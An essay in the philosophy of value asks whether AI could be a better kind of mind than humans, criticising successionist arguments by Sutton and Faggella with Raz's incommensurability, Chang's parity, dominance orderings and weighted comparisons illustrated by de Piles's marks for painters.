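# Can One Kind of Mind Be Better Than Another? Incommensurability, Parity and the Excellences of Humans and AI

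## The claim that AI is simply better than humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity. Many successionists think that advanced AI would be a better kind of mind than the human mind, and that humans should therefore give way. One reply is that the two kinds of mind excel in different ways, so perhaps neither is better overall. People dance, make art and keep up friendships over decades, while machines calculate and search far faster than any person can.

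That reply depends on a question in the philosophy of value: given any two good things, must one be better than the other, or the two be equally good? The most relevant work on this question is by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. No published work appears to make the whole argument about human and machine minds, so several of its steps apply ideas that Raz and Chang developed for other purposes.

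### What successionists say

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a Turing Award winner, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable. His argument has four premises: that no government or other body gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

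The steps and the conclusion are all predictions, except the point about government, which describes the present. An inevitable change can still be bad, and Sutton told Patel that bad outcomes are possible. He gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. He asked listeners to take the universe's standpoint instead of the human one. The universe's history, as he tells it, runs from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed beings. Animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting this transition. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he likewise moves from calling AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" to advising people to embrace it with courage and pride.

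Elsewhere Sutton mostly denies that humans hold a privileged place. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued at a 2023 conference session that humans are not the final or ultimate beings and should not resist the rise of AI. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as saying he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Someone could agree that humans have no privileged place and still doubt that AI ranks higher.

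Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, wants AI developers to aim at a "worthy successor" to humanity. The journalist Shaun Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes Faggella's definition of this successor as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from ability, which is a large inference. A news report reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society instead defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would "gladly prefer" it to humanity as the judge of where life goes next. These definitions could pick out different beings, because people often hand a decision to a judge whose life they consider worth no more than their own.

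Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did members of think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. In his keynote, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now. He asked whether AI might carry it much further, into kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine. Some guests hoped to merge with machines, while a researcher from a large AI company was content for humans to die out, reasoning that AIs learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

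Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to a recollection repeated in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argues that building intelligent machines and then ushering in human extinction would be the best thing for humans and for the rest of life on Earth. The cosmologist Martin Rees says people should step aside on the condition that the machines are conscious, according to the subtitle of *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast.

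### Four meanings of "better"

Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a blog post about a talk by the writer Sam Harris, responds to the prediction that AI will overtake humanity by asking what AI will be better at. It objects that Harris treated intelligence as an unproblematic yardstick. Successionists' claims of superiority come in at least four kinds. AI may be better at tasks, getting more right answers or getting them sooner. It may be a more excellent mind, with capacities and activities that are finer in themselves. It may have a better life, meaning things go better for the AI than for a person. Or its arrival may lead to a better future, with more good in the world overall.

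An AI can be better than humans at particular tasks without being a better mind. A pocket calculator is better at multiplication than any mathematician, but nobody considers it the more excellent mind. The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, is a harder case. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that even this machine would study physics, because physics would help it build better paperclip machinery, but that some worthwhile pursuits don't arise from every goal. The machine could outdo humans at physics and engineering and still lack much of what the post describes as desirable in a successor to humanity, such as distinct individuals, art and philosophy.

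A composer might write superb quartets while living in constant pain and without a friend. Her musical mind would be finer than her contented neighbour's, but most people would rather have the neighbour's life. The gap between how good a mind is and how well its life goes could be wider with AI. A machine that is not conscious might do brilliant mathematics without having a life that can go well or badly, which is one reason why a condition like Rees's matters.

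Better lives do not guarantee a better future either. Suppose a single conscious machine lives in bliss for a million years and kills all other life on Earth to keep itself running. Its life is better than any human's has ever been, but the world is worse. A better future is also possible without better minds or better lives. A group of honest but rather dull AIs might run the world so well that the future turned out better than if gifted, quarrelsome humans had stayed in charge.

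Faggella's case draws on all four. Capability and intelligence are, at least in large part, about task performance. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critic's essay, quotes him on a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", which ranks the minds themselves or their moral standing. The bliss in his keynote is part of a better life. Sutner reports Faggella's hope that a post-human intelligence would populate galaxies, which is a claim about the future as a whole. Each move from one of these to another needs its own argument, and the word "subsequently" does not supply it. The reply that humans and AI have different excellences addresses the claim that AI would be the more excellent mind. It bears on the claims about better lives and better futures only so far as they depend on that one.

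### Excellence, perfectionism and what a comparison requires

An excellence is a capacity, activity or achievement that is worth having or doing well for its own sake. Fast typing is useful, but few people would want it if there were nothing to type. Understanding a proof, playing the cello well and being a loyal friend seem valuable even when they lead to nothing else. In philosophy, perfectionism is the view that developing and exercising excellences is good in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it.

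The reply requires some view of this sort. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter will care how much of each the two kinds of mind contain, not how their excellences differ, so the reply gives that person no reason to reject Faggella's appeal to bliss. But perfectionism does not by itself favour humans. Someone who values understanding for its own sake has a reason to admire a mind that proves theorems no human can follow.

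Chang calls the respect in which someone compares two things the "covering consideration", and on her view "better" is incomplete until the speaker gives one. A surgeon is presumably not a better musician than a violinist, but is better to have nearby after an accident. The post by Conscious Entities makes nearly the same point with the question "better at what?" Some covering considerations are narrow, such as speed at mental arithmetic. Others, such as creativity, include several respects, and "excellence as a mind" would be very broad. A successionist who calls AI better than humanity has to say whether that means better as a mind, as a bearer of consciousness or as a ruler. Faggella's definitions of a worthy successor differ on this.

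A Vox article makes a complaint that sounds similar, asking "more valuable to whom?" It answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This complaint is about who does the valuing. A successionist could reject it and hold that the ranking of minds is the same from every standpoint, but would still have to answer Chang's question about the respect in which AI ranks higher.

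Trichotomy is the thesis that if two things are comparable with respect to a covering consideration, then one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good. The same pattern holds for height and weight, but Chang denies that it holds for values generally and adds a fourth relation, which she calls parity. If human and machine minds are comparable and neither is better, trichotomy implies that they are exactly equal, so the next slight improvement to the machines would put them ahead. Faggella's own podcast, The Trajectory, touches on this assumption in its description of an episode with the physicist Stephen Wolfram, which raises the question of whether intelligence is a "ladder of ascent", where any two positions are level or one is higher.

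### The reply as a numbered argument

With these terms the reply runs as follows.

1. Human and machine minds excel in different respects.
2. Neither is at least as good as the other in every respect.
3. No correct weighting of the respects settles the trade-off in AI's favour.
4. So AI is not better overall.
5. The case for succession at issue depends on AI being better overall.
6. So that case is unsupported.

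Step 4 could be true whether humans are better than AI, the two are exactly equal, they are on a par, or they cannot be compared. Step 6 is also modest, since a case can lack support and still have a true conclusion.

Premise 1 can be assessed partly by observation, using tests of what people and AI systems can do and studies of how people make art or sustain friendships. But only differences in excellence count, and no test can show which differences those are. For example, machines do not get tired, but whether tirelessness is good for its own sake or merely convenient is a philosophical question. Evidence about present systems is also limited because a worthy successor is a future system, which need not share their shortcomings. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, though hostile to successionism, warns that defences built on denying AI's capabilities will fail as those capabilities advance.

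How much premise 2 adds depends on how we read premise 1. If "excel in different respects" means that each kind of mind surpasses the other in some respect, premise 2 follows. If it means only that each has characteristic strengths, premise 2 would be false if a machine kept its own strengths and came to match all of ours. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs one relevant respect in which humans stay ahead. Humans will always lead in having human parents, but pointing this out would persuade only people who already side with humanity, so much of the argument over premise 2 has to be about which respects belong in the comparison.

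Premise 3 is the most purely philosophical, since no experiment can measure the correct weighting. A weighting determines how respects trade off against one another, such as how much mathematical insight would make up for an incapacity for friendship. Philosophers consider hard cases and ask whether well-informed judges would have to agree. If the judges disagree, the question is whether several weightings are acceptable or the judges just don't know the right one. A successionist can resist by arguing that machines would be so far ahead in some respects that every acceptable weighting favours them. The inference from premises 2 and 3 to step 4 also assumes that a mind's overall standing depends only on its standing in the various respects and their weights.

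Premise 5 has to be checked against what successionists actually argue. Faggella's definition in terms of moral value fits the premise well, but Sutton's argument for inevitability does not, because it doesn't rank minds by worth. The philosopher Derek Shiller's argument for replacement starts from how good the lives of artificial beings could be. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought defends handing control to AIs by arguing that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, so a handover only has to be better than the alternative. It also suggests a deal in which current values govern the surrounding region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Someone could accept all of this and still think human minds are as excellent as artificial ones. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that trying to build a worthy successor is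 worthwhile if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but in that case the successor is being compared with an empty world.

The same essay rejects the idea that a successor could be "better" in a way that means people should choose it over their own descendants. A separate question is whether superiority, if established, would justify replacement. *Alignment and succession*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes an engineered forest with peaches and walnuts on easily climbed trees, glowing mushrooms to see by at night, and no mosquitoes. The writer thinks this forest would be "pretty awesome" but would not want to replace all forests with it.

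## Dominance: at least as good in every respect and better in one

One thing dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. Dominance in this sense has nothing to do with power. If AI dominated humanity, nobody would have to decide how much friendship matters compared with mathematics, because humans would not be better in any respect that counts. Premise 2 of the reply rules out such dominance.

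Suppose k respects matter when comparing x and y. Write x₁ for how well x does in the first respect, x₂ for the second, and so on, and likewise for y. x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every respect i, and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one. The definition compares x and y only within a single respect at a time, so we can apply it without deciding whether a gain in one respect makes up for a loss in another.

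### A ranking with gaps

Dominance produces a partial ordering, which may leave some pairs unranked, unlike the complete ordering that height gives. It is still a ranking, because nothing dominates itself, and if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z.

The French critic Roger de Piles supplied a good example in 1708, when he gave 56 painters marks out of 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression. He declined to add up the marks, and Ginsburgh and Weyers (2014) report in *Évaluer l'Art* that he made the table partly to amuse himself. The marks below come from the list in Graddy's *The Extraordinary Art Critic Roger de Piles (1635-1709)*. The totals were added later.

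| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 65 |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 65 |
| Le Brun | 16 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 56 |
| Van Dyck | 15 | 10 | 17 | 13 | 55 |
| Poussin | 15 | 17 | 6 | 15 | 53 |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 37 |

Raphael dominates Le Brun and Poussin. Poussin dominates Michelangelo, so Raphael does too. Neither Le Brun nor Poussin dominates the other, because Poussin has the higher mark for drawing and Le Brun has higher marks for everything else. Rubens dominates Van Dyck, whom he matches in colour and beats in the other three respects. Neither Rubens nor Van Dyck dominates, or is dominated by, any of the other four painters. Dominance therefore ranks five of the fifteen pairs and leaves the other ten unranked.

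Given these marks, Raphael is ahead of Le Brun on any view of what matters in painting, even though Raphael and Rubens remain unranked against each other. The gaps therefore do not make the rest of the ranking a matter of taste.

But the marks may be wrong. The art historian Thomas Puttfarken, whom Graddy quotes, complained that the table makes Michelangelo look like a total failure. Since Poussin dominates Michelangelo, no weighting of the four respects can put Michelangelo ahead. Anyone who thinks Michelangelo was the greater painter has to dispute the marks or argue that de Piles left out a respect that matters. People who disagree about whether an AI dominates humans would have the same two options.

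Dominance also requires that minds can be ranked from worse to better in each respect. Ginsburgh and Weyers borrow a distinction from economics between "vertical" characteristics, such as a computer's memory, which every buyer wants more of at a given price, and "horizontal" ones, such as the colour of its case, on which buyers differ. Accuracy in reasoning looks vertical, but a taste for solitude looks horizontal, so if two minds differ only in that taste, neither dominates the other.

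### Ranking artworks by dominance alone

Some philosophers of art have tried to work out how far critics can compare works without weighting their properties. According to Focosi's *Il ruolo del confronto nella critica artistica* (2013), Bruce Vermazen made the first extensive attempt in a 1975 article. Vermazen considered only properties that people value independently of a work's other properties. He held that critics can compare the degree to which two works have the same property, such as intricate verse in two poems, but not degrees of different properties, such as Masaccio's skill in modelling figures and Turner's handling of light.

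Vermazen then gave each property a numerical grade. The scales can differ, so one property might be graded from 1 to 3 and another from 1 to 5. If two works have the same properties, one is better when its grade is appreciably higher in at least one property and the remaining grades are about equal. A work graded (3, 2, 2) is better than one graded (3, 2, 1). Works graded (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) remain unranked, even though a critic can compare them property by property.

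If "about equal" allows small losses, the rankings can go in a circle. Suppose a difference of 1 is appreciable but 0.9 is not. Start with a work graded (5, 5, 5), and repeatedly raise one grade by 1 while lowering the other two by 0.9, taking the three properties in turn. Each new work counts as better than the one before, but after six steps the grades are (3.4, 3.4, 3.4), and the first work is better than the final one in every respect. Strict dominance avoids this circle because it allows no losses, however small. Whole-number grades avoid it too, provided each step on the scale is appreciable.

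In *Evaluating Art* (1988), George Dickie extended the scheme to include flaws as well as merits and to allow properties to interact. Suppose two novels are both witty and melancholy, and each property improves both novels, but only in the second does the combination add further value. Dickie's scheme leaves the novels unranked because they no longer have the same properties. That seems too strict when the only difference is an added merit, since the first novel could score zero for the combination, and the second would then dominate. The case is harder if wit and melancholy reinforce each other in one work while wit and some third property do so in the other, because each work then has a merit that the other lacks.

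Interactions of this kind could matter for minds. A friend's good memory is worth more because she cares about what you told her, so separate scores for memory and care would leave out part of what is good about her.

Henry John Pratt thinks that Vermazen and Dickie give up too early. Focosi reports Pratt's example of two rock songs, one with a livelier rhythm and the other with deeper lyrics. Pratt argues that the first is better because rhythm has historically mattered more than words in rock. Focosi is unconvinced, because Bob Dylan excels at lyrics and Led Zeppelin at rhythmic energy, and few critics would dare to rank either above the other. Pratt (2024) later argues in *Comparability and Value in Comic-to-Film Adaptations* that works in different art forms are comparable too, since critics do compare films with the comics they come from. Such comparisons presuppose that the works share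 respects in which they can be compared, and he proposes narrative, pictorial, historical and referential ones.

Pratt's suggestion about rock amounts to a claim about weights. If rhythm counts for more than lyrics in rock, critics can rank songs that dominance leaves unranked. People and AI systems don't share a genre whose critics have agreed on what matters most, so anyone ranking them has to defend the weights in some other way.

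### When neither dominates

Here is an invented example, with scores out of 10 for a human and a machine.

| | Embodied skill | Friendship | Art | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Machine | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The human leads in embodied skill and friendship, the machine leads in cognition, and they tie in art. Neither dominates.

Suppose that overall excellence is a weighted average of the four scores. Let w be the weight on cognition, and let the other three respects share the remaining weight equally. The human averages 8 across those three, so the human's overall score is 8(1 − w) + 5w, or 8 − 3w. The machine averages 5, so its overall score is 5(1 − w) + 10w, or 5 + 5w. The machine therefore leads exactly when w is greater than 0.375. If all four weights are equal, w is 0.25 and the human leads by 7.25 to 6.25. If cognition has half the weight, the machine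 leads by 7.5 to 6.5.

The threshold also depends on how the remaining weight is divided among the other respects. If it all goes to friendship, the machine comes out ahead only when cognition has more than 6/11 of the total weight, or about 0.55. If it all goes to art, any weight on cognition puts the machine ahead, because the two minds tie in art.

One mind can be better than another even if neither dominates. A weighting is admissible if the correct standards of value allow it. Suppose those standards require cognition to have between 0.5 and 0.7 of the weight, with the rest shared equally. The machine would then rank higher on every admissible weighting, so it would be better overall despite being a much worse friend. If the range were 0.2 to 0.3, the human would rank higher on every admissible weighting. The rankings conflict only if the range includes weights on both sides of 0.375.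 The reply therefore needs premise 3 as well as premise 2, and a list of things that humans do better cannot establish step 4.

In de Piles's table, Le Brun leads Michelangelo by 8 points in composition, 4 in colour and 8 in expression, but trails by 1 in drawing, so dominance ranks neither above the other. If composition, colour and expression have equal weight, Michelangelo comes out ahead only when drawing has more than 20/23 of the total weight, or about 87%. Anyone who accepted the marks and thought that drawing was at most half of painting would have to rank Le Brun higher.

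The economist Amartya Sen developed a general method for such cases. Some economists had argued that comparing one person's gain with another's loss was purely normative and had no scientific content. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer that without an exact rate of exchange between his welfare and theirs. Sen therefore let the weights on different people's welfare vary within limits, and kept only the rankings that held under all the permitted weights. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) describes the wider field, social choice theory, as a general approach to evaluating social possibilities, including assessing inequality and poverty.

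The same method works when the weights attach to respects instead of people. Then x ranks above y if x scores at least as high as y under every admissible weighting and higher under at least one. In mathematical terms, the result is the intersection of the separate rankings, since it contains only what they have in common.

If W contains just one weighting, the method ranks every pair except exact ties. If W contains every possible weighting, the method gives the same results as dominance, because some weightings put all the weight on one respect, and so x cannot rank above y if it is worse in any respect. Most views about value fall between these extremes. Ruling out weightings may add ranked pairs but never removes any, provided that the remaining weightings give some weight to every respect.

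The ranking of Raphael and Rubens depends on how the qualities are weighted. Raphael leads by 5 points in drawing and Rubens by 5 in colour, while each leads by 1 in one of the other two qualities, composition and expression. If those two have equal weight, Raphael is ahead exactly when drawing matters more than colour. Artists and critics at the time argued over whether it did, and de Piles took the side of colour. Graddy compared his marks with prices from 1740 onwards and found that the influence of drawing on price steadily declined up to 1960, while the influence of colour appears to have grown. Prices are a poor guide to merit, but they show that buyers changed how they weighed the two qualities. If it is admissible to give more weight to either drawing or colour, Sen's method leaves Raphael and Rubens unranked.

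The method does not determine whether an unranked pair is incomparable or on a par, and Wlodek Rabinowicz's model of parity starts from a similar set of permissible rankings. It also does not specify which weightings are admissible. Sen preferred to leave such questions to public discussion and reasoned argument. So far, everyone in such a discussion about minds would be human, and a successionist could reasonably suspect them of choosing weights that suit themselves.

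### Weights, units and composite indices

A weight has no meaning until the units are fixed. Suppose cognition in the invented scores were marked out of 100 instead of 10, so that the human had 50 and the machine 100. Neither mind has changed, but with equal weights the machine now wins by 28.75 to 18.5, whereas before it lost by a point. The threshold above which cognition's weight makes the machine win falls from 0.375 to about 0.057.

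The statement "cognition deserves a quarter of the weight" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much cognition a point of cognition stands for and how much friendship a point of friendship stands for. A weighted average also assumes that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 9 to 10, which may be false of friendship. Dominance avoids both problems because it uses only the order within each respect, and changing the scale doesn't change that order.

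We could try to avoid the problem by multiplying the scores. Ginsburgh and Weyers report that Mairan and Algarotti suggested this in the 1750s for de Piles's marks. If we multiply every cognition score by ten, both products also grow tenfold and the ranking stays the same. In the invented example, the human scores 2,520 and the machine 1,050. But the choice to multiply also affects the ranking. Raphael and Rubens tie when we add their marks, but Rubens is slightly ahead when we multiply them. De Piles gave Caravaggio zero for expression, so his product is zero however well he used colour.

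A composite index combines several measures into one number, so its makers must decide how much weight to give each. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines measures of health, education and income, and critics have questioned its weights. AI developers and researchers also use composite indices to compare models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, when the models could use tools. Astra beat Fable 5.1 on a set of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that the research organisation Epoch AI uses. Neither model dominated the other, but a composite index still placed both on one scale.

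Such an index can be useful to someone choosing a model for general work. Its weights might be sensible, and other sensible weights might give the same order. But ranking two models on an index doesn't show that one is better overall, since the index would rank them whether or not the correct standards did. One score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, point out that if one thing can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, a one-dimensional scale such as the real numbers cannot represent their values accurately.

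Sometimes researchers can work backwards from overall verdicts to the weights behind them. Ginsburgh and Weyers did this with the 270 films nominated for the Best Picture Oscar between 1950 and 2003. They treated the other Oscars as respects, scored each film by which of them it had won, and estimated the weights that best accounted for the Best Picture winners. Five awards mattered: director (2.34), screenplay (1.16), costumes (1.06), leading actor (0.67) and editing (0.61). The formula picked the winner in 45 of the 54 years, and in seven of the next ten, which they had not used to estimate the weights.

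The overall verdicts of some 5,000 voters were therefore fairly consistent with a single set of weights. This is evidence that people can combine different merits in a stable way, but weaker evidence about what makes a film good. Costumes get almost the same weight as the screenplay, perhaps because the lavish historical films that win for costumes also tend to appeal to the Academy. A successionist who surveyed people about human and machine minds might also find stable weights, but would still have to show that they were correct.

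### More respects, fewer rankings

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of respects grows. Suppose we pick two items at random, ties never happen, and doing well in one respect is unrelated to doing well in another. Each item then has a one in two chance of being ahead in any given respect, and a (1/2)ᵏ chance of being ahead in all k respects. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.5 for two respects, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten.

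De Piles's marks roughly fit the pattern. Ginsburgh and Weyers looked at ten of his painters, who happen to have the ten highest totals. By Graddy's figures, one painter dominates the other in 8 of the 45 pairs, or 18%, compared with the 12.5% the formula gives for four respects. Ties account for some of the excess, because a tie in one respect does not prevent dominance, and five of the eight pairs include a tie.

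Respects are usually correlated, and a positive correlation makes dominance more likely. For two normally distributed respects with correlation ρ, the probability that one of two random items dominates is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This is because the gaps between the two items also have correlation ρ, and one item dominates whenever both gaps favour it. With no correlation the probability is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 at ρ = 0.5 and to about 0.86 at ρ = 0.9. A negative correlation lowers it, so if people who were good at one thing tended to be bad at the other, dominance would be unusual even with two respects.

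Correlation matters more when there are many respects. If k respects are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the probability of dominance is 2/(k + 1). For ten respects that is 0.18, about ninety times the probability for ten independent respects. A long list of respects may therefore contain less variety than it appears to. Graddy describes an earlier statistical analysis of de Piles's marks in which two underlying factors explained 85% of the variation in all four.

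Although dozens of respects seem to count when we compare minds, these formulas don't show that AI is almost certain not to dominate us, because a human and an AI are not a random pair. Correlations describe a population, such as human beings, among whom those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. We can infer little from them about a machine with a different origin. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably good at algebra too, while a pocket calculator can multiply but can't do algebra.

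AI developers also choose what to improve. They can see where their systems fall behind people and work on those respects, or they may concentrate on profitable skills and neglect friendship. Whether today's gaps close therefore depends on developers' decisions and on what turns out to be feasible, and a formula for random draws accounts for neither.

The list of respects also reflects what the people who write it already know about the contestants. Dividing "art" into painting, song and dance gives humans more chances to keep a lead. Adding a respect can easily destroy dominance, but can create it only where the two were equal in everything else. A long list therefore makes premise 2 easy to satisfy, but a respect added just to block dominance may deserve very little weight, in which case it does not support premise 3.

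In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) defines a superintelligence in the usual way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His diagram of one shows it ahead of a human in all but three of 20 domains. If the human leads in even one of those three, the superintelligence does not dominate, though many weightings of the domains would probably put it ahead overall. All of the domains are cognitive, so a machine that led in every one could still be worse than a human at dancing or friendship.

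Sotos also describes a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. He imagines a human working with a savant. The pair performs at least as well as a human alone in all 20 domains and far better in two. With 20 independent respects, the chance that one of two random items dominates the other is about one in 524,000, but the human with a savant dominates the human alone by design. This assumes that the person loses nothing by relying on the machine. A navigator who always follows the software may gradually get worse at reading maps. If map-reading is one of the respects that count, the pair dominates only if the software makes up for the lost skill.

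## Raz on incommensurable values and standards that belong to a kind

A careful person can weigh everything that matters about two options and still be unable to rank them. The Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that in many such cases no ranking exists. In chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he calls two options incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes this definition.

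The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer, so the two lengths are not incommensurable in Raz's sense. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, keeps the word for things that lack a common unit and uses "incomparable" for things that cannot be compared. Raz uses the two words interchangeably. But his definition requires only that neither thing is better and that the two are not equal, so it leaves room for a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

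### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Raz's example is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal in value, a slightly improved legal career, such as one with a shorter commute, would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, because a shorter commute is hardly enough to decide whether to practise law or play the clarinet. So the two careers are not equal.

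Raz draws a general test from the same reasoning. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Without the first condition, a poor career and a superb one would count as incommensurable, since plenty of careers are better than the poor one but not better than the superb one.

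Any pair that passes the test is incommensurable, but some incommensurable pairs might not pass. If two works of art were so good that nothing could be better than either, we could not use the test to find out whether they were equal, because it needs a third work that is better than one of them.

Admissible weightings can model the example. Suppose that only service to other people and artistic value matter, and that the legal career scores 8 and 3 on them while the musical career scores 4 and 7. With weight w on service and 1 − w on artistic value, the legal career's overall score is 3 + 5w and the musical career's is 7 − 3w. If any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible, the legal career leads when w is above 0.5 and trails when it is below. If the legal career's service score rises to 8.5, its overall score improves on every admissible weighting, but at w = 0.4 it still trails the musical career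 by 5.2 to 5.8. It ranks above the musical career only once its service score reaches 10. Raz does not derive incommensurability from weights, but the model shows that the pattern in his test is consistent.

### Rough equality, indifference and vague language

People often call two options roughly equal when they differ only slightly in value, or when little depends on the choice. Two breakfast cereals might be roughly equal in both ways. Incommensurable options can be close in value, but they need not be. In the model, legal careers that score 7 and 9 for service are both incommensurable with the musical career, even though the one that scores 9 is much better than the other. Much also depends on a choice between careers, because it affects decades of a person's life.

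Indifference is the attitude of not minding which option one gets. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will prefer either one if a penny is added to it. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may care intensely about the decision and stay undecided even if one comes with a small bonus.

The difference between equality and incommensurability also matters for a series of choices. Suppose the lawyer gives up her job for the clarinet, and later gives up the clarinet for a slightly worse legal job. If the first two careers were equal, the second move would be a mistake, because the worse legal job would also be worse than the clarinet. If they are incommensurable, neither move takes her to something worse, but she ends up with a worse legal job than the one she first had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome thinks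 this is puzzling only if she has not repudiated her earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that careers need commitment to succeed, so the reasons for choosing one are also reasons not to keep switching.

Raz also separates incommensurability from the "general indeterminacy of language". "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not settle, and "better" may have them too. In such a case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is neither true nor false that one option is better or that the two are equal. When options are incommensurable, these claims are false. If Raz is right about the two careers, a more precise vocabulary would not produce a ranking. Broome, however, thinks that supposed cases of incommensurability are really cases of vagueness.

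### Goods that people refuse to exchange

Raz's second argument concerns what certain goods are. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz holds that social conventions make such reactions part of what companionship is, so that a person who does not react this way has some other kind of relationship.

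Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs this argument before criticising it. She points out that money has little value of its own, so friendship has to be compared with what money buys. A million dollars might pay for an operation that saves your mother's life, and the comparison would then be between friendship and her life. Chang therefore restricts the comparison to what she calls mere market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise.

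People do give up friendships for money indirectly. Many move far away for a better-paid job, and their friends don't usually feel that the friendship has been sold. Similarly, most people would refuse a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for work that involves such exposure. Raz explains the difference by what the acts symbolise. Someone who moves for work is balancing companionship against other parts of life, while someone who takes cash to stop seeing a friend treats the friendship as something for sale.

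On Chang's reconstruction, Raz then asks what belief could explain the refusal. A friend who thought the friendship worse than the money, or only equal to it, would have no reason for such high regard. A friend who thought it better would have a reason not to sell, but should also be happy to buy friendships at a good price, and people are not. That leaves the belief that neither is better and that they are not equal. Raz concludes that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". In his view, someone who says that money matters more to her than friends makes no mistake, provided she realises that this makes her incapable of having friends.

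### How far Raz can answer Chang

Chang objects that this argument makes a philosophical belief part of friendship. You surely don't stop being a friend if you judge that your friendship is worth more than a dollar. And if you have never considered whether friendship and money are comparable, your answer when a philosopher asks can hardly determine whether all your past friendships were real.

A defender of Raz could reply that friends need not have put the belief into words. Raz compares the belief to respect for another person, which people can have without a theory of respect. A friend might believe in incommensurability just by never treating the friendship as something with a price. This explains how someone who has never considered the question can hold the belief. But somebody who thinks friendship is vastly better than money might behave the same way, so the behaviour is not evidence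 of a belief in incommensurability.

Chang also points out that incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express high regard for friendship in particular. Someone might think a limerick incomparable with lift music without admiring either. Chang suspects that Raz's argument gains its appeal from a looser use of "incomparable", as when a listener calls a pianist's performance incomparable and means that it is far better than the others.

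Raz's defender has a better reply here, which is that what an act or belief symbolises depends on social conventions as well as on logic. People price almost everything in money, so holding that something has no price is a way of honouring it. Nobody prices things in friendships, so holding that money has no price in friendships shows no disrespect for money. But Chang notes that friendship could also lack a price because no amount of money could be as good as it, and in that case friendship is better.

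She also rejects the claim that only a belief in incomparability explains why people refuse both to sell a friendship and to buy one. A person might think it best to avoid any direct exchange, second best to have the friendship and third best to have the money. That person would refuse both trades but still rank friendship above money. Raz concedes that people's choices fit such a ranking but denies that it represents how they value things. If it did, he argues, they would have to condemn anyone who chose money over friends as acting against reason, and most people, on reflection, do not.

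Chang thinks that in some circumstances they should. If someone has the necessities of life but neither friends nor luxuries, and has an equal chance of obtaining either, pursuing luxuries would be a mistake. She also doubts that people object to buying friends as such. Nobody can simply buy a friendship, but a lonely person with a yacht might gladly give it to God in return for a history shared with a friend. Chang explains these cases by "emphatic" comparability, the relation between higher goods such as friendship and lower goods such as a cruise.

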